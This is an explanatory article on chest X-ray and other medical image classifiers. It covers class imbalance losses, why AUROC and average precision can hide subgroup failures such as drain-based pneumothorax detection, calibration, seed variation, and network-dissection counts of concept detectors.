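# Which clinical concepts medical image classifiers learn, and why AUROC and average precision can miss the difference

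## How an image classifier is trained, scored and searched for concepts

A medical image classifier is a neural network that takes an image, such as a chest X-ray, and outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each finding on a fixed list, which might include pneumonia and pneumothorax (air in the chest around a collapsed lung). Researchers train it on labeled images. They usually compare classifiers by AUROC and average precision (AP), which summarize how well the numbers separate images that show a finding from images that don't. Two classifiers can have nearly the same scores on both metrics and still respond to different things in the image. For example, one might respond to the thin edge of a collapsed lung and the other to the drain used to treat it. Their scores could be similar as long as most of the positive test patients already have a drain. To tell such classifiers apart, researchers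 have to examine the activations inside the network.

### One X-ray, from pixels to fourteen numbers

*CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) describes a classifier that is a useful example because several later studies reused its architecture. The classifier is a convolutional network with 121 layers, and its input is an X-ray shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels. A convolutional layer slides small filters across its input. Each filter produces a grid of activations, called a feature map, with high values wherever the local pattern matches the filter. The channel that produces a feature map is called a unit.

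The grids get coarser with depth. *Densely Connected Convolutional Networks* (2016), which describes the architecture, lists grids of 56 by 56 cells early on, then 28 by 28, 14 by 14 and finally 7 by 7. In the 7 by 7 grid, neighbouring cells are 32 pixels apart on the shrunken X-ray, so a small nodule may fall within a single cell. *Deep multiscale convolutional feature learning for weakly supervised localization of chest pathologies* (2018) says the standard network locates small pathologies poorly because of this repeated down-sampling.

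The last convolutional stage has 1,024 units. Their activations for one image, taken together, are that image's representation at that layer. The network next replaces each feature map $f_k$ by its mean $\bar f_k$, which leaves 1,024 numbers, and the final layer takes a weighted sum of them for each finding $c$:

$$z_c = b_c + \sum_k w_{c,k}\,\bar f_k, \qquad p_c = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z_c}}$$

The second formula is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Each of the fourteen findings has its own sigmoid, so the outputs need not add up to 1, and one X-ray can score high for both pneumonia and fluid around the lung.

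### Training when positives are rare

During training an algorithm adjusts the filters and weights to lower a loss, a number that is large when the outputs disagree with the labels. For yes/no labels the standard choice is binary cross-entropy (BCE). With $y_c = 1$ if the image shows finding $c$ and 0 if not, the fourteen-finding version of CheXNet has the loss

$$L = \sum_{c=1}^{14}\left[-y_c \log p_c - (1-y_c)\log(1-p_c)\right]$$

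If the classifier outputs 0.1 for an X-ray that shows pneumonia, the loss for that image is $-\ln 0.1 = 2.30$. If the X-ray doesn't show pneumonia, the same output gives a loss of only $-\ln 0.9 = 0.11$. Every image has equal weight in the total loss, which becomes a problem when one label is much more common than the other.

They usually are. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017), in *ChestX-ray8*, released the NIH ChestX-ray dataset, which in its fourteen-finding version holds 112,120 frontal X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health. Some of its label counts:

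| Finding | Positive images | Share of all images | Negatives per positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infiltration | 19,871 | 17.7% | 4.6 |
| Effusion | 13,307 | 11.9% | 7.4 |
| Pneumothorax | 5,298 | 4.7% | 20 |
| Pneumonia | 1,353 | 1.2% | 82 |
| Hernia | 227 | 0.2% | 493 |

This large difference in how often labels occur is called class imbalance. Usually, a given finding has few positive images and a great many negative ones. A network that ignored the image and always predicted the hernia base rate of 0.2% would have a mean BCE loss of about 0.015 for hernia. Recognizing hernias perfectly could therefore lower that loss by at most 0.015. For infiltration, the same calculation gives 0.47, a possible reduction about thirty times as large.

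An imbalance loss changes how much positive and negative (or rare and common) examples count. Rajpurkar and colleagues used one for the version of CheXNet that detected only pneumonia, giving the positives as a group the same total weight as the negatives. They returned to plain binary cross-entropy (BCE) for the version that detected fourteen findings. *Deep Learning-Powered Classification of Thoracic Diseases in Chest X-Rays* (2025) still used BCE as its baseline and compared it with focal loss, which gives less weight to images that the network already classifies easily.

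### Scoring the order of the outputs

Suppose a network scores five test images for a single finding. It gives the two positive images 0.30 and 0.12, and the three negative ones 0.20, 0.05 and 0.02. A cut-off of 0.5 would label all five negative and miss both positives, but the ranking is almost right, because the only error is that the negative image at 0.20 ranks above the positive one at 0.12.

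AUROC measures that order. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Here, two positives and three negatives make six pairs. The positive image at 0.30 scores higher than all three negatives, and the one at 0.12 scores higher than two of them but lower than the one at 0.20. The positive image scores higher in five of the six pairs, so AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

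AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues (2021), in *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics*, build the curve by using each score as the cut-off, from highest to lowest, and plotting sensitivity (the share of positives that score at or above the cut-off) against the false positive rate (the share of negatives that do). For the five images, sensitivity is 1/2 over the first third of the horizontal axis and 1 over the rest, so the area under the curve is again 5/6.

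AP starts from precision, the share of true positives among all images at or above a cut-off. At the rank of the first positive, precision is 1 out of 1. At the rank of the second it is 2 out of 3. AP is the mean over the positives, (1 + 2/3)/2, which is also 0.83. The agreement is an accident of this example, as a few rearrangements show:

| Order, highest score first | AUROC | AP |
|---|---|---|
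| + − + − − | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| + − − + − | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| − + + − − | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| + − + − −, with ten copies of each negative | 0.83 | 0.58 |

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, derived the general relation. Write AUPRC for the area under the curve of precision against sensitivity, which AP estimates, FPR for the false positive rate, and let $t$ run over the scores of the positive images:

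$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}_t\left[\text{FPR}(t)\right], \qquad \text{AUPRC} = 1 - P(y=0)\;\mathbb{E}_t\left[\frac{\text{FPR}(t)}{P(\text{score} > t)}\right]$$

Apart from the fixed share of negatives, $P(y=0)$, AUPRC differs from AUROC in that it divides by the share of images that score above $t$. That share is small near the top of the ranking, so a false positive there lowers AUPRC a lot. When a positive and the negative just below it swap places, AUROC drops by the same amount anywhere in the ranking.

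Researchers disagree about which metric to trust when positives are rare. Mosquera, Ferrer and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of class imbalance on chest x-ray classifiers*, found that 57 of 68 papers from 2019 and 2020 used AUROC as the main metric, and argued that it makes classifiers of rare findings look better than they are. Their own network, trained on the NIH images, had an AUROC of 0.91 for edema and 0.89 for effusion, but its areas under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) were 0.05 and 0.39. McDermott and colleagues reject the general rule that AUPRC is the better metric under imbalance. They argue that the choice should depend on which mistakes matter in use, and they prove that AUPRC can favour improvements for the patient group with more positives.

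This dispute matters less when comparing two classifiers on the same test images, because the share of positives is the same for both. It matters more that AUROC and AP depend only on the order of the scores. Suppose a second network gave the five images scores of 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.40 and 0.10, in the same order as before. Both metrics would stay at 0.83, though a cut-off at 0.5 would now catch both positives, with one false alarm. A training loss that pushed all outputs upwards without changing their order would not change either metric.

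### Concepts, and three things to ask about them

A clinical concept is a property with a clinical name that an expert can mark as present in an image or a region. One example is consolidation, where fluid or other material fills lung tissue that should hold air. A concept does not have to be a disease, so a chest drain also counts.

The easiest annotation to produce is a label for the whole image, and people who build large datasets mostly get these labels by running software over existing reports. Wang and colleagues labeled the NIH images this way. Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019), in *CheXpert*, did the same for 224,316 chest X-rays of 65,240 patients at Stanford Hospital, marking each of 14 observations as positive, negative or uncertain. For skin, researchers often use the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) archive, which holds close-up images of skin lesions with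 diagnoses such as melanoma.

Labels extracted from reports contain errors. Wang and colleagues tested their text-mining method on a separate set of reports that people had annotated. Its precision was 0.90 overall but 0.66 for pneumonia, so about a third of its pneumonia labels were wrong. It also found only 40% of the masses.

An image label also doesn't show where the finding is. To mark the location, an expert draws either a bounding box, which is a rectangle around the finding, or a mask, which marks its exact pixels. Both take the expert far longer than assigning a label. A board-certified radiologist drew the NIH dataset's 1,600 boxes on 983 images, 200 for each of eight findings. The six findings that Wang and colleagues added later, including consolidation and hernia, have no boxes. In *Towards Semantic Interpretation of Thoracic Disease and COVID-19 Diagnosis Models* (2021), Khakzar,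 Musatian and colleagues therefore used a second, COVID-19 dataset with masks for pathologies, parts of the lung and medical apparatus.

With such annotations a researcher can check where in the image a prediction came from, or, as people often put it, where the network looked. The class activation map used for CheXNet answers this by applying the final layer's weights to the feature maps before averaging:

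$$M_c = \sum_k w_{c,k}\, f_k$$

The score $z_c$ for finding $c$ equals the mean of $M_c$ over its 49 cells plus the constant $b_c$, so the map shows how much each location contributes to the score. High values inside the radiologist's box are only partly reassuring, because a bright patch over the right side of the chest could be a response to the collapsed lung or to the drain that lies across it.

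To find out which concept a single unit responds to, a researcher runs many annotated images through the network, keeps only the unit's strongest activations, and measures how much these overlap the boxes or masks of each concept. If the overlap with a concept exceeds a set threshold, the unit counts as a detector of that concept. This method can name what the unit responds to, which a class activation map cannot do. However, it can only identify concepts that somebody has annotated, and the number of detectors depends on the threshold. Khakzar and colleagues therefore emphasize comparisons between networks and give little weight to the absolute number of detectors.

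Neither procedure shows what the prediction depends on. A representation encodes a concept if a researcher can read the concept out of it, for example with a linear model fitted to predict "drain" or "no drain" from the 1,024 averaged activations. The network uses the concept if changing it in the representation changes the prediction. In the formula for $z_c$, a unit in the last convolutional layer may respond reliably to drains but add nothing to the pneumothorax score because its weight $w_{c,k}$ for pneumothorax is zero. Khakzar and colleagues also warn that a highly activated feature map need not contribute to the output. A count of concept detectors is therefore evidence of what a network encodes, but evidence of what it uses requires an intervention or at least a measure of contribution.

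### The claim under test

Khakzar, Li and colleagues (2022) make the most direct case that two classifiers with equal scores can have learned different concepts, and that the loss can be the cause. In *Analyzing the Effects of Handling Data Imbalance on Learned Features*, they reported roughly equal AUROC and AP for networks trained with BCE or one of three imbalance losses, and concluded that the imbalance losses made the networks encode more pathology-related concepts.

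Two classifiers can have the same AUROC and average precision but learn different features. Each finding's score reduces 1,024 numbers to one, and very different sets of 1,024 numbers can rank the test images in the same order. An average over all test images can also hide a group of patients on whom the two classifiers behave differently. Whether imbalance losses shift the features towards pathology is a harder question, and answering it takes experiments.

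Whether two networks score equally needs checking each time. In 2017, Wang and colleagues compared plain and weighted cross-entropy on the same architecture. The weighted loss raised AUROC from 0.73 to 0.81 for cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) and from 0.52, close to guessing, to 0.63 for pneumonia, but barely changed it for infiltration, which had far more positives. Comparisons on rare findings are also noisy. A test set with a fifth of the NIH images would contain about 45 hernias. Mosquera and colleagues repeated their training on five random splits of the data and found that performance varied most between splits for the most imbalanced findings. Two networks with similar scores on such a finding may therefore differ by an amount the test set is too small to detect.

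## Pneumothorax detection: how an average score hides different behaviour

Doctors usually treat a pneumothorax by putting a drain, a plastic tube, between the patient's ribs to let the air out. The tube is much easier to see on an X-ray than a small pneumothorax. Many pneumothorax images in hospital archives were taken after treatment began, so a network can classify most of its positive images correctly by detecting the tube.

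Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues measured how this affects the score in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2020; preprint 2019). They used a public reproduction of CheXNet trained on the NIH images. A radiologist reviewing the network's mistakes noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no chest drain. Oakden-Rayner, who is a radiologist, then labeled the test images by hand for drains, and the team scored the images with and without drains separately.

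| Pneumothorax images | AUROC | Sensitivity at 50% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| With a drain | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Without a drain | 0.77 | 0.85 |

Drains appeared in 80% of the pneumothorax images in the test set. Among the images that the network classified as positive, 90% of those with a drain had a pneumothorax, compared with 60% of those without one.

The team named the problem hidden stratification. A label like "pneumothorax" covers groups of patients whose images look quite different. Nobody has labeled these groups, and the average score can be high even when the network does badly on one of them. Here it does badly on untreated patients, the group that matters most, because an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal and patients with a drain have already been diagnosed.

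The gap in the table doesn't prove that the network detects drains, because it could have other causes. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point out that small untreated pneumothoraces are so subtle that radiologists often miss them, so a network that ignored drains might also do worse on that group. They found similar gaps where no visible treatment revealed the diagnosis. A hip fracture classifier with an AUROC of 0.994 detected 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. On bone X-rays labeled only "normal" or "abnormal", AUROC was 0.91 overall, 0.98 for images with metal implants and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease, which is hard to see and badly labeled.

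A classifier can also do worse on a subgroup because it is rare in the training data. In a controlled test on ordinary photographs, the team removed 75% of the dolphin images from the training set of a classifier trained to recognize marine mammals. Its accuracy fell by 4 points on marine mammals as a whole and by 14 points on dolphins.

### A drain detector with an AUROC of 0.875

The arithmetic of AUROC explains how a good average can coexist with a bad subgroup. Split the positive images into subgroups, let $\pi_g$ be the share of positives in subgroup $g$, and compare every subgroup with the same negatives. A randomly chosen positive comes from subgroup $g$ with probability $\pi_g$, so

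$$\text{AUROC} = \sum_g \pi_g\,\text{AUROC}_g$$

A classifier with an AUROC of 0.95 on the 80% of positives with a drain and 0.70 on the 20% without one has an overall AUROC of 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.90. A classifier that scores 0.90 on both groups has the same overall AUROC but is much better for untreated patients, who have no drain.

Suppose a classifier doesn't respond to the lung at all, and gives one high score to every image with a drain and one low score to every other image. Suppose also that 80% of the positives and 5% of the negatives have a drain (the 5% is invented for the example). A positive with a drain then scores higher than 95% of the negatives and ties with the rest. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC for positives with a drain is 0.975. A positive without a drain ties with 95% of the negatives and scores lower than the rest, so the AUROC for these positives is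 0.475. The weighted mean is 0.875, about what the real network scored.

The real network must respond to something besides drains, because its AUROC of 0.77 on images without drains is far above chance. The example shows that an overall AUROC of 0.87 is compatible with almost any mixture of drain detection and this other signal.

The published figures don't quite fit the formula. With drains in 80% of the positives, subgroup scores of 0.94 and 0.77 should average to 0.906, but the reported overall score is 0.87, a difference too large to be rounding. The sensitivities have the same problem, and both columns would fit if about 60% of the positives had drains. The team may have compared each subgroup with its own negatives, in which case the simple formula doesn't apply, but they don't say. The gap between the subgroups is large enough that the main finding probably holds, though the exact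 numbers warrant some caution.

### Average precision, and averages over findings

AP is also a mean over the positive images, so a subgroup with 20% of the positives contributes 20% of the terms. AP doesn't separate by subgroup as cleanly as AUROC, because the precision at each positive's rank also counts higher-ranked positives from other subgroups. It also gives much more weight to the top of the ranking, as we saw from the AUPRC formula.

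If the highest-ranked positive is at rank 2 and swaps places with the negative above it, precision at that positive rises from 1/2 to 1. If the tenth positive instead swaps with a negative to move from rank 100 to rank 99, precision there rises from 0.100 to 0.101. The first swap adds about 500 times as much to AP as the second, although both add the same amount to AUROC. An improvement on untreated pneumothoraces might therefore barely change AP if these cases sit low in the ranking.

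Because of this difference, McDermott and colleagues argue that the intended use, rather than class imbalance, should decide the metric. They recommend AUROC for comparing models before their use is decided, and also for screening, where missing a case does the most harm and the cases at risk of being missed have low scores. They recommend AUPRC where false positives are expensive and fairness between groups isn't a concern, such as when choosing a few candidate molecules for costly laboratory tests.

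A simulation compared selection by AUROC with selection by AUPRC in two groups of patients, one with 5% positives and one with 1%. It repeatedly generated a few random reshufflings of the scores and kept the one with the best overall value of the chosen metric. Selecting by AUROC improved the ranking in both groups, while selecting by AUPRC improved it in the group with more positives and made it worse in the other. Tests on four real datasets showed the same pattern more weakly, with mixed results where the groups had similar rates of positives. None of these datasets consisted of images, and the theorem that predicts the pattern assumes perfect calibration in the group with fewer positives, which real classifiers rarely have.

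They dispute the widespread belief that AUPRC is the better metric under class imbalance. They found 424 papers that state it, 167 of them without a citation.

Mosquera and colleagues reasonably point out that when negatives vastly outnumber positives, much of the ROC curve describes cut-offs with so many false alarms that no hospital would use them, yet those cut-offs still count towards AUROC. For choosing a cut-off in a clinic, this seems to deserve more weight than McDermott's group gives it. When comparing two networks on the same images, as here, it makes sense to report both metrics. Agreement on both is a stricter condition than agreement on one, but the drain example shows that even a strict condition on averages can leave much of the networks' behaviour undetermined.

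Prevalence matters more once researchers average over findings. A random ranking has an expected AUROC of 0.5 for any finding, but its AP is roughly the share of positives, which in the NIH images is 0.18 for infiltration and 0.002 for hernia. Common findings therefore contribute most of the mean AP over fourteen findings. Doubling the AP of a rare finding from 0.05 to 0.10 raises the mean by less than 0.004.

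Because mean AUROC weights all findings equally, a network could lose 0.13 on hernia and gain 0.01 on each of the other thirteen findings without changing the mean. A typical test set contains only a few dozen hernias, so even a reader who checked the hernia score might attribute the loss to chance.

### The same order with different outputs

Subgroups and findings disappear in an average. The size of the outputs disappears because, as the five-image example showed, AUROC and AP use only their order. The table returns to that example, with the original scores as network A, and adds a measure that does depend on the size of the outputs, the Brier score:

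| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of the two positives | 0.30, 0.12 | 0.90, 0.70 |
| Scores of the three negatives | 0.20, 0.05, 0.02 | 0.80, 0.40, 0.20 |
| AUROC | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| AP | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Recall at a cut-off of 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Brier score, positives only | 0.63 | 0.05 |
| Brier score, negatives only | 0.01 | 0.28 |

Recall, also called sensitivity, can differ between models even when their features are the same. In the formula for $z_c$, the constant $b_c$ shifts every image's score by the same amount. Adding 2.5 to it would change A's outputs to 0.84 and 0.62 for the positives and 0.75, 0.39 and 0.20 for the negatives. Recall at a threshold of 0.5 would rise from 0 to 1 without any change to the filters. So a loss that raises recall at 0.5 may have changed only this constant in the final layer.

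The Brier score in the table is the mean squared difference between the output and the label (1 or 0). It depends partly on calibration, meaning whether the outputs work as probabilities. If a network is calibrated, 20% of the images it scores at 0.2 show the finding. In a review by Mosquera and colleagues, only 9 of the 54 chest X-ray papers with imbalanced test sets considered calibration in any form.

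They then trained the CheXNet architecture on the NIH and CheXpert images, using binary cross-entropy without class weights, and computed Brier scores for each finding. The ordinary score looked similarly good across findings, but the score on positive images alone was consistently worse for the rare ones. The ordinary score missed this because rare findings have so few positive images. For example, a network that gave every image the hernia base rate of 0.2% would have an excellent-looking Brier score of 0.002, but a score of 0.996 on the positives, which is nearly the worst possible. They suggest adding the positive-only and negative-only scores to get a "Balanced Brier score", so that the many negatives can't hide poor scores on the positives.

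That fixes the masking, but the Balanced Brier score needs careful interpretation. The base-rate network in this example is perfectly calibrated, yet its score is poor because it can't distinguish positive images from negative ones. Mosquera et al. acknowledge that a poor value may come from calibration, discrimination or both. The balanced score is lowest when the outputs are the probabilities for a population with as many positives as negatives, so a network that overstates the probability of a rare finding can score better than one with accurate probabilities. This complicates comparisons between losses designed for class imbalance, and a plot of outputs against observed frequencies would be easier to interpret.

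### Ten trainings of one retina classifier

The examples so far have shown that classifiers with equal scores could behave differently. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour et al., 2020) tested whether ordinary training produces such classifiers. It calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many networks that do equally well on the usual test set but differ in ways that matter in use. D'Amour and colleagues trained the same network several times, changing only a small thing such as the random starting weights. They confirmed that the test scores were nearly equal, then tried the networks on images that differed from those in the usual test set.

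One of their cases was a classifier for diabetic retinopathy, which is retinal damage caused by diabetes. They took a network that others had trained on ordinary photographs and trained it further on retinal images from the United States and India. They did this ten times with different random starting weights. The stress test used images from a type of camera that was absent from the training data.

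AUROC varied more between the ten networks on the new camera than on the standard test set. The new-camera set was much smaller (287 images against 3,712), which alone would make scores vary more, so the team tested whether size could explain the difference and got a p-value of 0.007. They also plotted calibration curves for two of the networks. The two curves nearly coincided for each of the four familiar cameras but clearly diverged for the new one. The two networks had the same training data, architecture and loss, but they had come to process images differently, which the standard test did not reveal.

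The second medical case, a classifier of skin conditions, gave weaker evidence. The team again trained ten versions and compared their accuracy within each skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I (palest) to VI (darkest). They then shuffled the skin-type labels to see how much variation small groups would produce by chance:

| Skin type | Test images | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| II | 437 | 0.29 |
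| III | 2,619 | 0.54 |
| IV | 798 | 0.03 |
| V | 109 | 0.42 |

Only the result for type IV is notable, and one value of 0.03 among four tests is weak evidence. The team call the result exploratory.

Their experiment on ordinary photographs used fifty networks and gave a much clearer result. The standard deviation of accuracy across the networks was 0.1 percentage points on the standard test images and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated copies. Networks that did well on the standard images did not reliably do well on the corrupted ones.

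The retina result complicates comparisons between losses. If a new random seed is enough to change how a network processes images, then networks trained with BCE and with an imbalance loss may differ for reasons unrelated to the loss. The comparison needs several training runs for each loss, and the difference between losses has to be distinguishable from the differences between seeds.

The same problem affects claims about the scores themselves. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra, 2025) calculates how much larger an improvement must be to support a claim of superiority once variation between seeds is included. It builds on an analysis by Christodoulou and colleagues, who considered a claim that method A beats method B doubtful if there was at least a 5% probability that B was as good or better. By that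 standard, 86% of the classification papers they analysed made doubtful claims, even before accounting for seeds.

Sanchez and colleagues added a term for it. In the version for segmentation, where a network outlines a structure in an image, the standard error of the difference between two methods becomes

$$SE^2 = \frac{s^2}{n} + \delta_A^2 + \delta_B^2$$

Here $n$ is the number of test images, $s^2$ is the variance across images of the difference between the methods, and $\delta_A$ and $\delta_B$ are the standard deviations across seeds. A bigger test set shrinks only the first term. With both deviations at 0.01, the standard error can't fall below 0.014, so even with unlimited test images a difference would have to exceed about 2.3 points to be significant at the 5% level. For classifiers, the same amount of noise was added to the reported accuracies. In the simulations, differences of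 around one point were unreliable at any test-set size, and a difference had to exceed three points to support a confident claim.

It is unclear how far this applies to large chest X-ray datasets. The value of 0.01 came from studies whose run-to-run deviations in AUROC ranged from 0.002 to 0.024, with test sets of 82 to 188 cases. Sanchez and colleagues expect less variation on larger test sets, though they think it may remain substantial within subgroups. Seeds can also hide a real difference as well as produce a spurious one of a point or two, so "roughly equal AUROC" after training once with each loss is weak evidence that two losses perform equally.

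### What finer scores recover

One could fairly argue that most of these problems require better scores, which can be computed without looking inside the network. Subgroup AUROC revealed the drain problem, and recall at a chosen cut-off and a calibration plot would distinguish network A from network B.

Comparing networks at a fixed point on the ROC curve can also distinguish those whose curves have the same area but different shapes. *AUCReshaping* describes a way to fine-tune a network to improve one part of the curve. On a pneumothorax task, this barely changed AUROC, from 0.930 to 0.933. But at the cut-off that caught 98% of the pneumothoraces, the share of images without pneumothorax that the network correctly classified rose from 65% to 77%. (The researchers coded pneumothorax as the negative class, so their table gives this as sensitivity at 98% specificity.) With a different pre-trained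 network, however, the same measure fell slightly.

The best evidence that subgroup testing can find consistent performance as well as hidden failures comes from *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* (Seah, Tang and colleagues, 2021), which tested a commercial network trained to detect 124 findings. Three specialist radiologists labeled 2,557 chest X-ray studies for pneumothorax, drains, fractures and air under the skin. For simple pneumothorax, the kind that hasn't pushed the structures in the middle of the chest sideways, AUROC was 0.981 overall and 0.986 in studies without a drain. It was lowest in patients who were not upright, at 0.968, which was still within the margin of 0.05 that the team had set.

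Seah and colleagues credit the long list of labels. Training a network to report drains and pneumothoraces as separate findings should make it less likely to confuse them, and "not upright" was the only subgroup they tested that was missing from the list. This explanation is plausible, but they did not compare the network with one trained without the extra labels, and they concede that its high overall performance might be the reason. They also tested it on images from the same population as its training data. Most of the team worked for the company that sells the network and paid for the study, although co-author Oakden-Rayner declared no interests.

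Another option is to exclude images that show a drain. *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* excluded all of them and still reported AUROCs above 0.94. It contrasts this with an earlier system that reached 0.92 on a dataset where about half of the pneumothorax images showed a drain.

If a classifier ranks pneumothoraces well when no image contains a drain, we can conclude without inspecting its internals that it responds to something other than drains. The result doesn't show what the classifier responds to, or whether it would use a drain if one were present. To check whether it uses drains, a researcher could see whether it gives overly high scores to images with a drain but no pneumothorax.

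This analysis is possible only if someone thinks to check for drains. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that clinically relevant failures don't always correspond to the patient information available to developers. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) adds that splitting the test set by recorded attributes can't reveal failures caused by unrecorded properties of the image signal.

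Automatic searches for subgroups are meant to fill this gap, usually by grouping images with similar representations. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried a simple version on their pneumothorax images. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in the group with many errors and 84% in the group with few errors, so a person comparing the groups would probably have spotted the pattern. The same method barely separated the subgroups in the bone X-rays. The 2026 spectral study found that training pushes a network to discard variation that is irrelevant to its labels, so the property that defines a failing subgroup may be hard to find in the representation. Such a search also requires access to the network's internal representations.

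Even with a perfect list of subgroups, no score computed from a network's outputs on the test images can show which of two visible features the network responds to if those features always appear together in the images. To find out, researchers have to alter the images, find new ones or examine the network's activations.

The other gap concerns concepts that a network encodes but doesn't use. If a unit responds to chest drains but its outgoing weights are all zero, deleting it would change no output, so no subgroup score, calibration curve or recall could depend on it. Khakzar and colleagues' claim about imbalance losses is about what networks encode, so researchers have to measure the units themselves to test it.

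## CheXpert, 2021: counting concept detectors with and without a weighted loss

In 2021 Khakzar and colleagues trained two networks on the CheXpert images, one with plain BCE and one with weighted BCE. They then counted the units in each network that responded to named clinical concepts. They reported that the weighted loss didn't improve the scores, but that the network trained with it had about 50% more of these units. The meaning of this difference depends on how they counted the units.

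They used network dissection, the overlap test for single units. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) describes the test for networks trained on ordinary photographs.

### From activations to a count of detectors

For a unit $k$ and a concept $c$, the procedure on chest X-rays runs as follows:

1. Pass all the images through the network and collect the unit's activations at every position in its grid. Choose a threshold $T_k$ so that 0.5% of them exceed it.
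2. Enlarge the unit's grid to the size of the expert's annotation by bilinear interpolation, which fills in smooth values between neighbouring cells.
3. Mark every pixel where the enlarged grid reaches $T_k$. The marked pixels form a binary mask $M_k(x)$ for image $x$.
4. Compare the mask with the expert's region $L_c(x)$. Add up the overlaps over all images that contain the concept, and divide by the summed area that either the mask or the region covers. The result is the intersection over union (IoU):

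$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

5. Count the unit as a detector of the concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04.

In this made-up image of 6 by 6 pixels, B marks pixels only in the radiologist's box, U marks pixels only in the unit's mask, and X marks pixels in both.

```
.  .  .  .  .  .
.  B  B  B  B  .
.  B  B  X  X  .
.  B  B  X  X  .
.  .  .  U  U  .
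.  .  .  .  .  .
```

The intersection has 4 pixels and the union has 14, so the IoU for this image is 0.29. Suppose a second image also shows the finding, in a box of 10 pixels, but the unit stays below its threshold everywhere. This adds nothing to the intersection and 10 to the union, so the IoU over both images is 4/24, or 0.17. That is well above the cut-off of 0.04, which a unit could pass by marking only one correct pixel in every box of 24.

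The per-unit threshold is sensible for comparing losses because if a weighted loss doubled all of a unit's activations, the threshold would double too and the mask would stay the same. A change in the count must therefore come from a change in which images, or which parts of them, activate the unit most.

The threshold also limits how high the IoU can go. Suppose a finding appears in one image in ten and covers 20% of each of those images. The 0.5% of total area that a perfect detector marks would all fall in those images, covering 5% of their area. Even if all of it were inside the box, the IoU would be 5/20, or 0.25. If the unit were equally active in all images, it would mark only 0.5% of each, and the IoU would be at most 0.025. A very selective unit can therefore have a low IoU, so the cut-off is less lax than it looks for large findings.

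### 100 detectors against 65

Both networks used DenseNet121, the CheXNet architecture. The team counted 14 distinct concepts across the NIH boxes and the COVID-19 masks, with consolidation marked only in the masks.

The network trained with the weighted loss had 100 concept detectors, compared with 65 in the unweighted one. It had considerably more pneumonia detectors, three times as many consolidation detectors, and detectors for a wider range of concepts. Neither AUROC nor the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall at a chosen cut-off) improved. The team don't report the values, so readers can't check how close the two networks' scores were. The totals also include any detectors of lung regions and medical apparatus, so some of the extra 35 may not detect disease.

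Khakzar and colleagues attribute the new pneumonia detectors to the weighting, because pneumonia is rare in CheXpert. They give its prevalence as 0.027%, and that of consolidation as 0.066%. Both figures look like fractions with a percent sign added by mistake:

| Source | Pneumonia | Consolidation |
|---|---|---|
| Khakzar and colleagues, as printed | 0.027% | 0.066% |
| The same numbers read as fractions | 2.7% | 6.6% |
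| Irvin and colleagues, training studies | 2.44% (4,576) | 6.78% (12,730) |

A prevalence of 0.027% would mean about 61 pneumonia images among CheXpert's 224,316, but Irvin and colleagues count thousands of positive studies. *Enhancing Network Initialization for Medical AI Models Using Large-Scale, Unlabeled Natural Images* (2023) includes a table that gives 2.5% and 6.0%, based on images instead of studies. The remaining differences are small enough to come from different counting methods or subsets of the data.

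At the corrected figure of 2.7%, there are 36 negatives for every positive, whereas at 0.027% there would be about 3,700. The experiment therefore covers a moderate imbalance with thousands of positive examples, and doesn't show that a weighted loss can produce detectors from a few dozen images.

It is also unclear how much extra weight pneumonia received. The loss multiplies the term for positive labels by a factor β, which the team define as the ratio of negative to positive labels in a batch of training images. Their formula doesn't index β by finding. If they computed it separately for each finding, a pneumonia label would get a weight of about 36 on average. If they pooled all the labels in the batch, pneumonia would get the same weight as every other finding, including more common ones such as effusion. That weight would be roughly 5, judging by the CheXpert label counts, and the explanation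 by rarity would be harder to defend.

CheXpert's labels mark pneumonia as uncertain in 8.34% of studies, more than three times as often as they mark it positive. The team can't have counted these uncertain cases as positive, because the prevalence would then be about 11%, but they don't say whether they counted them as negative or left them out.

### Networks trained without labels for each finding

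If detectors appeared only for findings the network had labels for, we might learn little from them beyond what the labels already contain. Khakzar and colleagues therefore also trained networks on much vaguer targets.

One pair of networks only had to separate healthy from unhealthy X-rays. The training set combined CheXpert, the NIH images and BrixIA, a set of X-rays of COVID-19 patients with severity scores. The network trained without weighting had few detectors, mostly for cardiomegaly or the cardiomediastinum (the heart and the structures around it in the middle of the chest). The weighted network had many detectors for consolidation, pneumonia and atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), all of which the unweighted network lacked. It still had fewer detectors in total than training with full labels produced.

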